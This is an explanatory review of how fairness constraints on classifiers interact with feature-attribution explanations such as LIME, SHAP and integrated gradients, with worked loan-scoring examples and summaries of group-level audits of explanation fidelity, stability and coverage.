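# How fairness constraints on classifiers affect the quality of explanations for different groups

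## Fairness constraints, feature attributions and two ways to compare explanations between groups

A fairness constraint requires a classifier's decisions, or its error rates, to be more equal between demographic groups. Developers can apply it to the training data, the training process or the finished scores. Many classifiers that help to decide on loans, jobs and medical care also come with explanations, usually a list of numbers for how much each input counted. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, describes algorithmic fairness and explainable AI as largely independent fields. Both are needed to study whether fairer decisions come with better or worse explanations, and for which groups.

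Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three features: yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands, and years in the current job. Its classifier starts at 30 points, adds half a point per thousand of income, subtracts one point per thousand of debt and adds two points per year in the job. Anyone with at least 40 points gets the loan. The average applicant earns 50, owes 20 and has 5 years in the job, so they score 45. Ana earns 40, owes 30 and has 8 years in her job, so she scores 36 and the bank turns her down.

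The explanation of her score compares her with the average applicant. Her lower income lowered her score by 5 points, her higher debt lowered it by 10, and her longer employment raised it by 6, leaving her 9 points below the average. Each of these three changes is an attribution, a measure of how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. Anyone can read these attributions off the formula, but attributions for a neural network or a large collection of decision trees have to come from a separate method, whose quality can vary.

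### Two measures of decision fairness

Decision fairness means that a classifier's decisions or error rates are equal between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the bank.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Approvals among them | 48 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Approvals among them | 12 | 10 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the positive decision:

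P(approval | group A) − P(approval | group B) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

The 80% rule, a related American rule of thumb for hiring, uses the ratio instead. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned it into a formal test. The bank would fail this test because 0.40 / 0.60 is about 0.67, which is below 0.8.

The equalized odds gap compares error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of approvals among people who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share among people who would default. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, add the two differences:

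|TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = |0.80 − 0.60| + |0.30 − 0.20| = 0.30

A classifier that made no errors would approve 60 people in group A and 50 in group B, so its equalized odds gap would be zero but its demographic parity gap would be 0.10. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds partly because a perfect classifier can fail demographic parity. They also objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

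Both gaps depend only on the true outcome, the decision and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious because they use neither the features nor the form of the model. To prove that such measures are limited, they construct two imaginary populations. In one, repayment varies with the group, and the most accurate score adds group membership to a feature such as financial activity. In the other, repayment depends on income alone, and the most accurate score is income itself. The joint statistics of group, outcome and score are identical in the two populations, so no oblivious test can distinguish the scores. Feature attributions could, because only the first score uses group membership as an input.

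### Where a constraint can act

The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) follows the usual classification of fairness constraints into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, depending on whether they act before, during or after training. A model with any of these constraints is a constrained model, and its counterpart without one is an unconstrained model.

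Before training, developers can resample the data, repeating or dropping rows until the groups are comparably represented. They can also keep every row and give some more weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Resampling was the most common pre-processing approach in a study of GitHub projects, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), appearing in 20.7% of the repositories.

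A more invasive option is to change the features. Feldman and colleagues "repair" a feature by replacing each person's value with one from a distribution shared by all groups, while keeping the person's rank within their own group. In their invented example, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with 750 are both at the 95th percentile for their sex, and after repair both have 625. Developers can also repair a feature partially. A half repair would give him 562.5 and her 687.5, which preserves more of the original information but also more of the difference between the groups. Any explanation of a model trained on fully repaired data would refer to a score of 625, which neither person obtained.

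During training, the simplest device is a penalty. The training procedure minimises prediction error plus λ times a measure of unfairness, and a larger λ buys a smaller gap at some cost in accuracy. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, state the requirement as a hard limit instead. For demographic parity they look for the classifier h that solves

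minimise P(h(X) ≠ Y) subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | group) − P(h(X) = 1)| ≤ c for every group,

where X stands for the features, Y for the true outcome and c for the violation they are willing to tolerate. Their algorithm works in rounds. It trains an ordinary classifier, checks which limits that classifier breaks, raises the cost of breaking them, and trains again on reweighted examples. The result is a lottery over the classifiers from the different rounds, with one drawn at random for each prediction. That complicates explanation, because an attribution could describe either the classifier drawn for Ana or the average over all of them.

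Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict the group from the classifier's output. Each training step adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce its own error and increase the adversary's. Once the adversary can do no better than guessing, the output carries no information about the group, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. In a toy example with a group indicator r and a second feature u that correlates with it, ordinary training gave a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, so r still influenced the score, but its coefficient became negative.

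After training, a lender can give each group its own cut-off without changing the model. If the bank lowered the cut-off for Ana's group from 40 to 35, her 36 points would get her the loan. This is usually not enough for equalized odds, because a single cut-off per group seldom equalises both error rates at once. Hardt and colleagues show that equalized odds may require two cut-offs per group and a lottery for people whose scores fall between them. They compared fairness criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender who profits when at least 82% of borrowers do not default. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with one cut-off for all races, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

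New cut-offs do not touch the score. Ana's attributions would still be −5, −10 and +6, now attached to an approval.

### How explanation methods produce attributions

Several explanation methods use a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex classifier, either near one case or over all cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, such as a text with random words removed or an applicant with changed values, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), which shrinks with the copy's distance D from the original, and fits a linear model with at most K features to the classifier's outputs. The coefficients of that model are the attributions. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, and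 LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

A small K makes the explanation easier to read but less accurate, because it leaves out the effects of the remaining features. If the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear model will fit it well.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one moves the prediction. Since the size of a move can depend on what is already known, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature i among M features,

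φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over the sets of features that exclude i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The attributions plus the average prediction equal the model's output exactly, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is how Ana's −5, −10 and +6 came about. For other models the number of subsets grows exponentially with M, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

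Integrated gradients applies to neural networks and other models with a computable slope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input x′, such as a black image or an average applicant, and draw a straight line from it to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i accumulates the model's slope along that line:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

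Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, Ana's three attributions would be the same as those from SHAP.

SHAP and integrated gradients can give different attributions when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, so each input gets half of the credit. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one everywhere along the line from the baseline to the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they argue that their method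 is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply repaired versions. Comparisons between groups therefore need to use the same method and baseline for both groups.

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the classifier across all cases. To build one, a developer runs the bank's classifier on several thousand applicants and trains a shallow decision tree to predict the classifier's decisions rather than the true outcomes. The tree might refuse applicants whose debt exceeds 28 or whose income is below 35, and approve the rest. Anyone can follow these rules, but the tree's decisions will differ from the classifier's for some applicants.

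### What makes an explanation good

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the classifier it explains. If the tree agrees with the bank's classifier on 95 of group A's 100 applicants and on 85 of group B's, the fidelity gap is 10 percentage points. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, report this gap and also how far the group with the lowest fidelity falls below the overall average, which would be 5 points here. Because fidelity is measured against the classifier's outputs rather than the true outcomes, a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces all of the classifier's mistakes.

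This test is nearly uninformative for SHAP, because SHAP's attributions sum to the classifier's output by construction. So Balagopalan and colleagues measured a SHAP fidelity gap of zero whenever the explanation used every feature. But the individual attributions can be wrong even when their sum is correct. For example, attributions of −8, −8 and +7 would also add up to Ana's −9.

Faithfulness concerns the entries: do the features at the top of the list really drive the output? One test deletes them. Resetting Ana's debt to the average raises her score by 10 points, more than resetting any other feature would change it, so a list with debt at the top passes. Another test keeps them. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, hold the k highest-ranked features fixed, add a little random noise to all the others, and record how far the predicted probability moves.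 A large movement means that the explanation missed something important. (They file this test under fidelity, so the same word can stand for different measurements in different papers.)

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in such tests the output may change only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. For linear models, Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the explanation's top-ranked features with those that have the largest weights in the model, but this can penalise a correct explanation. For example, years in the job has the largest weight per unit in the bank's formula, but debt made the largest difference for Ana.

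Stability is the degree to which similar cases get similar explanations. If Ana's income rose by a hundred and the main reason for her refusal switched from debt to income, the explanation would be unstable. Dai and colleagues measure stability by adding noise to all features and averaging the distance between the old and new attributions. They measure consistency in a similar way, but run the method repeatedly on the unaltered case, because methods such as LIME involve random sampling that can change the attributions from one run to the next.

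Sparsity refers to how few sizeable attributions an explanation has. An explanation with three is easier to read than one with thirty. A difference in sparsity between groups need not be a defect. Dai and colleagues note that the model may use more features for one group, and that forcing the explanations to equal length would then reduce fidelity.

Plausibility is how well the features an explanation highlights match those that people marked as relevant. If loan officers mark debt and income, and the explanation highlights debt and postcode, it is half plausible. A similar test in image recognition measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may also have helped the network, so attribution outside the box is not an error.

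An explanation can be faithful to a model but implausible to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier did rely on those words, so a better explanation of it would have looked no more sensible.

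### Quality gap and attribution disparity

Researchers often use "explanation fairness" for two different comparisons between groups. A quality gap is a shortcoming of the explanations, which are better for one group than another by fidelity, stability or another measure. An attribution disparity is a difference between groups in which features the model relies on, as shown by attributions. If the explanations are accurate, this disparity is a fact about the model.

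Either can occur without the other. Suppose the bank's classifier used a different formula for each group, and the average applicant in each group had the same income, the same debt and a score of 45 points. Two applicants, one from each group, both earn 20 above the average and owe 10 above it. In group A, the income adds 10 points and the debt subtracts 5, for a total of 50. In group B, the income adds 6 and the debt subtracts 8, for a total of 43. Both applicants get the loan, and both explanations are exact. There is no quality gap, but the model adds fewer points for income and subtracts more for debt in group B. Popoola and Sheppard use a similar pair of hypothetical applicants in their survey to argue that a model can meet the usual standards of decision fairness and still apply different criteria to different groups.

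Now suppose that the bank approves any applicant, from either group, whose income is more than twice their debt. On a chart of income against debt, the boundary between approval and refusal is a slanted line. A shallow tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can only approximate this line with a few steps. If group A's applicants are far from the line and group B's are close to it, nearly all of the tree's errors fall on group B. The explanations are then worse for group B, even though the classifier treats applicants with the same income and debt identically. Balagopalan and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a straight line drawn over a curved boundary.

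The harm also differs. Dai and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features such as the hospital's name. Doctors learn to distrust the model for male patients, because accurate explanations reveal this reliance. For female patients, the explanations inaccurately list fever and heart rate, so doctors accept the model's mistaken diagnoses. The model relies on irrelevant features equally for both groups, so the harm comes entirely from the difference in explanation quality.

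Attribution disparity is the harder of the two to measure, because groups differ in their circumstances. The bank's original formula subtracts one point per thousand of debt for everyone. If group B's applicants owe more on average, debt will still get larger negative attributions in group B, even though the model treats everyone the same way. Popoola and Sheppard's definition therefore compares similar people, requiring that explanations follow the same distribution in every group among people with the same task-relevant features.

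In their paper on training, Popoola and Sheppard hold the person fixed instead. They compute the person's integrated gradients twice, using as baselines the average member of each group among those with the same true outcome as the person. They then scale both lists of attributions to the same length and measure the distance between them. This still does not isolate the model's behaviour. Suppose the average income and debt are 50 and 20 in one group and 40 and 25 in the other, with an average of 5 years in the job in both. Before scaling, Ana's attributions are −5, −10 and +6 against the first baseline and 0, −5 and +6 against the second, so the measure shows a disparity even though the model uses the same formula for everyone.

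A gap in explanation quality can also distort the measurement of attribution disparity, because researchers calculate the disparity from the explanations. If group B's explanations are less faithful than group A's, some of the difference between the two groups' attributions comes from the explanation method, and readers can't tell how much from a study that reports only the difference.

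## Audits of explanation quality by group in models without fairness constraints

Even without a fairness constraint, explanations often describe a classifier better for one group than for another. If the fidelity of a constrained model's explanations differs by 5 points between groups, the constraint may have created that gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged, depending on how large the gap was in the unconstrained model. Researchers began publishing audits of such gaps in 2022, first for models of tabular data and later for language models.

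### Fidelity gaps on four tabular datasets

On each of four datasets, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which gives every feature a fixed weight, and a small neural network. The classifiers predicted whether an American adult earns over $50,000, whether a law student passes the bar exam, whether a patient dies in intensive care, and whether a defendant reoffends. None of them used the person's sex or race as an input. The researchers explained each classifier with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a shallow decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

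They used two formulas for the gaps. With F for the fidelity over everyone, Fⱼ for the fidelity in group j, and G for the number of groups,

gap from average = max over j of (F − Fⱼ)

mean gap between groups = 2 / (G(G − 1)) × Σ over pairs j < k of |Fⱼ − Fₖ|

The gap from average is the shortfall of the worst-served group. The mean gap between groups averages the differences over all pairs, so with only two groups it is the ordinary fidelity gap. For LIME, with fidelity as the percentage of people for whom the surrogate and the classifier make the same decision, the gaps in percentage points were:

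| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression: from average | Logistic regression: between groups | Neural network: from average | Neural network: between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam | 5 (race) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 (sex) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps between groups were small for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear surrogate has nearly the same form as the classifier. The neural networks have curved decision boundaries, and on two of the four datasets LIME approximated them much less accurately for some groups than for others.

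The largest number in the table depends on how the training data was balanced. About 95% of the law students passed the bar, so a classifier could do well by predicting a pass for nearly everyone. To prevent this, Balagopalan and colleagues repeated the students who failed in the training data until they made up half of it. Without this step, the neural network's mean gap between groups was 2.9 points instead of 12.2.

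The worst-served group is sometimes the majority. When there are only two groups, the gap from average equals the gap between groups times the better-served group's share of the population. For the neural network that predicts income, that share is 6.9 / 20.6, or about one third, so the worse-served group is the other two thirds, who in this dataset are men. Across all 16 combinations of dataset, classifier and global surrogate that Balagopalan and colleagues list, the worst-served group was the largest group in seven cases, the smallest in six, and a racial group of intermediate size in three.

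The global surrogates also had their largest gaps on the bar-exam neural network, where fidelity for the worst-served group was 13.5 points below average with the additive model and 11.5 with the tree. Elsewhere the shortfall was at most 3.7 points. But agreement on decisions can hide a gap when nearly all decisions are the same. The logistic regression for intensive care predicted survival for 96% of patients, so a tree could match most of its decisions without approximating it well. The tree's rate of agreement differed by only 1.2 points between men and women. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity by AUROC, which here is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random patient predicted to die by the classifier than to one predicted to survive. The AUROC gap between men and women was 8.1 points.

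### Short explanations and refitted surrogates

SHAP's fidelity gap of zero depends on using every feature. Practitioners often shorten explanations to make them readable, and the attributions then no longer add up to the classifier's output. Suppose the bank shows Ana only her debt and her years in the job. Added to the average score of 45, these give 45 − 10 + 6 = 41, which is above the cut-off of 40, but the classifier gave her 36 and refused her. If refusals due to low income are more common in group B, dropping income from the explanations will cause more such errors in group B.

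On the intensive-care data, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gap in explanation quality between groups grew for both SHAP and LIME as they limited explanations to fewer features. The trend was similar on the income data. For global surrogates, the gap varied with the number of features but did not grow as steadily. An audit of full-length explanations may therefore understate the gaps in the short ones people receive.

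Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps by changing the surrogate without changing the classifier. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which fits the linear model once, finds the altered copies it gets wrong, and fits it again with more weight on those copies. The method requires no group information, which suits LIME because its artificial copies don't belong to any group. It reduced the AUROC gap for the neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. The improvement was statistically significant only on the income data, at a lenient threshold of 0.1, and a gap of 1 to 2 points remained there.

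The decision tree surrogate was trained on data in which cases from smaller groups were repeated until all groups were the same size. This did not help on most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap between groups for the logistic regression on intensive-care data. Balancing group sizes does not help much if a shallow tree cannot fit the decision boundary well for one of the groups.

### Stability, sparsity and differences between methods

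Besides fidelity, Dai and colleagues tested stability, consistency and sparsity. They compared men with women in data on German borrowers and on students, and racial groups in data on American defendants. For each dataset, they used six methods to explain a logistic regression and a neural network. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE approximate the model near one case. Integrated gradients, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad use the model's slope. Vanilla gradients take the slope at the input itself, while SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input.

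Of the 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual threshold of 0.05. Differences were most common in sparsity and in the fidelity test that adds noise to low-ranked features, with 11 of 36 comparisons each. Stability differed in 5 of 36 and consistency in 1 of 36. Neural networks accounted for 7 of the 11 differences in that fidelity test and 4 of the 5 in stability, but sparsity differed about as often for logistic regression as for neural networks.

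| Method | Share of comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 33.3% |
| SHAP | 29.6% |
| Vanilla gradients | 22.2% |
| LIME | 11.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% |
| MAPLE | 3.7% |

SHAP has no gap in the main audit by Balagopalan and colleagues but comes second in the audit by Dai and colleagues, where LIME does much better than in the first. The two teams used different datasets and also tested different things. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the explanation reproduces the classifier's output, while Dai and colleagues tested whether its top five features are the ones that matter. A ranking of methods by fairness is therefore meaningful only for a stated measure of quality. Dai and colleagues also found that half of the combinations with any significant difference showed it on only one measure.

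These percentages are also a poor measure of how large the gaps are. Dai and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random splits of the data and compared five averages for one group with five for the other. Their test uses only the order of those averages, so a tiny but consistent difference can be significant when a large but erratic one is not. LIME's consistency on the German credit data, for example, differed significantly between men and women, although its explanations barely changed from run to run for either group. Some gaps for neural networks were wider than those for logistic regression but not significant, because they varied more.

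### Causes that involve no fairness constraint

Dai and colleagues left the causes of the differences open. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues looked for these causes by simulating populations in which they could change one property at a time. Each population had 20,000 people in two groups, with two features and a yes-or-no outcome. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without group membership as an input, and measured LIME's fidelity gap.

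Raising the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% had little effect on the gap between groups. For a neural network without group membership as an input, the gap stayed at about 0.2 points. With that input, the gap was larger, at most 1.6 points, and shrank to 1.1 when the groups were equal in size. Group membership had no direct effect on the outcome in this simulation, so including it could only mislead the network.

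Covariate shift, a mismatch between the people in the training data and those the model is later used on, had a larger effect. This would happen, for example, if the only members of group B in a bank's training data were high earners. When the training data covered 20% of the disadvantaged group's range on one feature, the gap was 4.5 points for the network with the group input and 0.8 for the one without it. With full coverage, both gaps fell to 0.2 points.

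The largest gaps came from a concept shift, in which the same feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. In the most extreme simulation, a higher value of one feature made a positive outcome more likely in the advantaged group and less likely in the disadvantaged group, where its effect was also three times as strong. The gap reached 27.6 points for the neural network that did not receive group membership as an input and 5.9 points for the one that did. A likely reason is that the two features together almost revealed the group, so the network could infer it and apply a different rule to each group. This produces a sharply bent decision boundary, which a linear surrogate cannot match.

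The gap for logistic regression stayed below 0.6 points even then. A linear model without the group input cannot learn opposite rules for the two groups, so it was easy for LIME to explain. The gap was small because the classifier was simple, which does not show that it served both groups well.

Omitting a relevant feature also widened the gap for neural networks, from 0.3 to 1.6 points as the feature's effect on the outcome grew. It made almost no difference for logistic regression.

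Some of these results reversed on the real income data. Leaving out gender reduced the neural network's gap between men and women from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and leaving out nationality reduced it from 8.3 to 7.0, whereas the simulations of concept shift and omitted features had suggested the gap would grow. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the relationships in the income data are more complex than those they simulated. Their simulations show that each property can cause a gap in LIME's fidelity, but they don't provide a way to predict the gap in a new dataset.

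### Gender and the explanations of language models

Text is harder to audit than a table because gender appears in pronouns, nouns and context rather than in one column. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The largest had about 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. One dataset, GECO, contains pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and the model has to identify the gender. On the other datasets, the model had to recognise stereotypes or predict reoffending from criminal records written out as text.

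Dhaini and colleagues used seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes in the input. In 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and run, scores differed significantly between male and female inputs. In 54.8% the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect. The 72.4% is not comparable with the 18.5% that Dai and colleagues found, because Dhaini and colleagues compared the scores of individual texts within each run, so their test could detect much smaller differences.

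To check whether biased training text was responsible, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone. More than 80% of the runs still showed significant differences, and they conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute. But gender is also the label the model predicts in GECO, so a difference between genders cannot be separated from a difference between the two classes. For example, a classifier could look for feminine words and label everything else male. Its explanations would then differ between the classes, as they might in a task unrelated to gender.

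This problem does not arise in the reoffending data, because gender is only one input among several. Differences were less frequent there but still common, appearing in 63% of runs on two standard tests of faithfulness, which remove or keep the highest-ranked words. RoBERTa, the largest model, often had fewer differences than the smaller ones, so although neural networks had larger gaps than logistic regression, gaps do not necessarily keep growing with model size. Integrated gradients, the worst method in the audit by Dai and colleagues, had the lowest rate of differences here, at 49%, while SHAP again had one of the highest, at 59%.

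Plausibility can also differ between groups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports substantial gaps for ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. With integrated gradients, the gap was narrower for RoBERTa than for BERT.

Large language models can also justify their decisions in prose. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these justifications across demographic groups and finds significant differences on all eight of its measures, with the largest in vocabulary complexity and hedging. These measures concern how a justification reads, so a difference in hedging, for example, does not show that the justifications describe the model's reasoning more accurately for one group than for another.

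### Unequal access to interpretable decisions

Hybrid interpretable models give some people an exact explanation and others none, because they apply a short list of rules to the people the rules cover and send everyone else to a complex model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example for predicting reoffending. Its rules predict no reoffence for defendants aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes, and a reoffence for those aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, handles the rest. No rule covers defendants under 24, so they never receive an interpretable decision.

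Jabbar Zare and colleagues define a group's coverage as the share of its members whom the rules handle, and the interpretability coverage disparity as the highest group coverage minus the lowest. Every decision made by the rules has a perfect explanation, so this disparity is different from a gap in explanation quality. They tested four ways of building hybrid models on three datasets about reoffending, income and employment. They retrained each on a thousand resampled versions of the data and kept the most accurate models. In several cases the disparity by age, gender or race was close to 1, so the rules covered nearly all of one group and almost none of another. With one of the methods, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other racial groups.

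The disparity was usually largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three quarters of all people. If they handle nearly everyone or nearly no one, the groups can't differ much.

Equally accurate models often had very different disparities, so the researchers added a cap to two of the methods, which made them reject any list of rules with a disparity above 0.05. The cap reduced the disparity on new data with little loss of accuracy. It often made decisions more equal too, although it did not apply to decisions directly. Among models of the reoffending data whose rules covered more than three quarters of people, tightening a cap on the gender disparity from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the difference in true positive rates from about 0.25 to 0.18 and the demographic parity gap from about 0.22 to 0.16.

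### From an audit to the effect of a constraint

An audit compares groups under one model, but measuring the effect of a fairness constraint requires comparing the same groups before and after it is applied. Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that fidelity gaps were largest on the income and bar-exam data, where they considered the classifiers least fair. Their reoffending data do not fit this pattern. Those classifiers had a demographic parity gap of about 22 points, wider than the 16 to 18 points on the income data, yet LIME's fidelity gap was at most 2.4 points. The four datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether fairer classifiers have more equal explanations. The researchers went on to retrain two of the neural networks with a fairness constraint.

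One variation in their audit comes close to such an experiment. They repeated cases from the smaller groups in the classifier's own training data until all groups were the same size, which is a mild form of pre-processing. For the bar-exam neural network, this made LIME's explanations more equal across groups (the gap from average fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points) but made the decision tree's explanations less equal (the gap rose from 11.5 to 17.4 points).

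Retraining can also change the gap for reasons unrelated to fairness. LIME's 21.4-point gap had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over five runs, and most of the mean gap between groups came from the repetition of failing students, which had nothing to do with race. An experiment on a fairness constraint therefore has to repeat the training several times and keep everything else the same.

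## Derivations and proposed mechanisms: how a fairness constraint can change explanations

Some facts about the explanations of constrained models follow from algebra. One identity relates the gap in scores between two groups to the gaps in their attributions, and another relates the unfairness of a surrogate to that of the classifier it imitates. Neither identity determines whether a constraint makes explanations better or worse, because that depends on how the constraint changes the model. The proposed mechanisms for this are partly proved and partly conjectured.

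### Equal scores can hide opposing attributions

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, consider a classifier whose last layer is linear. The earlier layers can turn an image or a loan application into D numbers z₁, …, z_D in any way, but the score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

s = w₁z₁ + … + w_D z_D + b

The contribution of the k-th number is wₖzₖ, and the contributions add up to s − b. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the same holds for differences between group averages. For group a and true outcome y,

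Δ(a, y) = Σ over k of Δₖ(a, y),

where Δ(a, y) is the group's mean score minus the mean score of everyone with outcome y, and Δₖ(a, y) is the same difference for the k-th contribution. The total can be zero even if the individual differences are large, as long as the positive and negative ones cancel. The cancellation ratio measures how much of this happens:

C = 1 − |Δ| / Σ|Δₖ|

The ratio is 0 if all the differences have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Özbulak and colleagues use it as a diagnostic, not a measure of fairness, because a model with a large score gap and no cancellation also has a ratio of 0. They compare people with the same true outcome because they are interested in equalized odds. Without that condition, the identity applies to demographic parity. In both cases the identity concerns mean scores, and two groups with the same mean score can still have different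 approval rates.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and savings, both in standardised units, with a weight of 2 on each. Group A's average is higher by 1 for income and by 0.5 for savings, so the score gap is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. To remove the gap, the bank needs weights that satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0. The nearest such weights to (2, 2) are

(2, 2) − (3 / 1.25) × (1, 0.5) = (−0.4, 0.8),

where 3 is the old score gap and 1.25 is 1² + 0.5².

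| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on income and savings | 2 and 2 | −0.4 and 0.8 |
| Group difference from income | 2 | −0.4 |
| Group difference from savings | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score gap | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 3 | 0.8 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0 | 1 |

A higher income now lowers everyone's score. An applicant who is one unit above average on both features used to have attributions of +2 and +2, and now has −0.4 and +0.8. The new attributions look stranger because the model is stranger, but they describe its score exactly for both groups, so there is no quality gap.

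The change of sign is hard to avoid. If one group has the higher average on every feature, positive weights always produce a gap, so a linear model with no gap must have at least one negative weight or ignore the features. Real training minimises prediction error, not the distance from the old weights, so the exact numbers would differ. A similar reversal occurs in the toy example by Zhang and colleagues, where adversarial training made the coefficient of the group indicator negative.

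A fairness constraint can raise the cancellation ratio while reducing disparity. In the table, the ratio rises from 0 to 1 under the constraint, while the sum of absolute differences falls from 3 to 0.8. The remaining disparity comes from differences in the two groups' averages, not from different criteria, since the bank applies the same weights to everyone. If a neural network precedes the linear layer, it might also process the two groups' data differently, and the identity cannot separate that from a difference in circumstances.

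Özbulak and colleagues leave nonlinear final layers to further study. The addition requires only that attributions sum to the score minus a fixed baseline, so the layer does not have to be linear. SHAP and integrated gradients have this property for any model if both groups share a baseline, so the identity holds for them too. The identity does not show how often constrained models rely on cancellation, which Özbulak and colleagues examined in an experiment with 960 medical-imaging models.

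### A surrogate can make a fair classifier look unfair

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a similar identity for surrogates. Let B(x) be the classifier's output for person x and E(x) the surrogate's. The residual is ε(x) = E(x) − B(x), so E(x) = B(x) + ε(x). Averaging both sides within each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

demographic parity gap of E − demographic parity gap of B = mean ε in group A − mean ε in group B.

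The proof requires only that both outputs exist for the same people. It makes no assumptions about the form of the classifier, the sizes of the groups or whether group membership is an input. A version for equalized odds would average over people with the same true outcome.

Suppose a constrained classifier approves 40% of each group, and its surrogate approves 42% of group A and 33% of group B. The mean residuals are +2 and −7 points, so the surrogate has a demographic parity gap of 9 points although the classifier has none. Since 33 / 42 is about 0.79, the surrogate would also fail the 80% rule. Conversely, if a classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a surrogate that approves 50% of both makes the classifier look fair.

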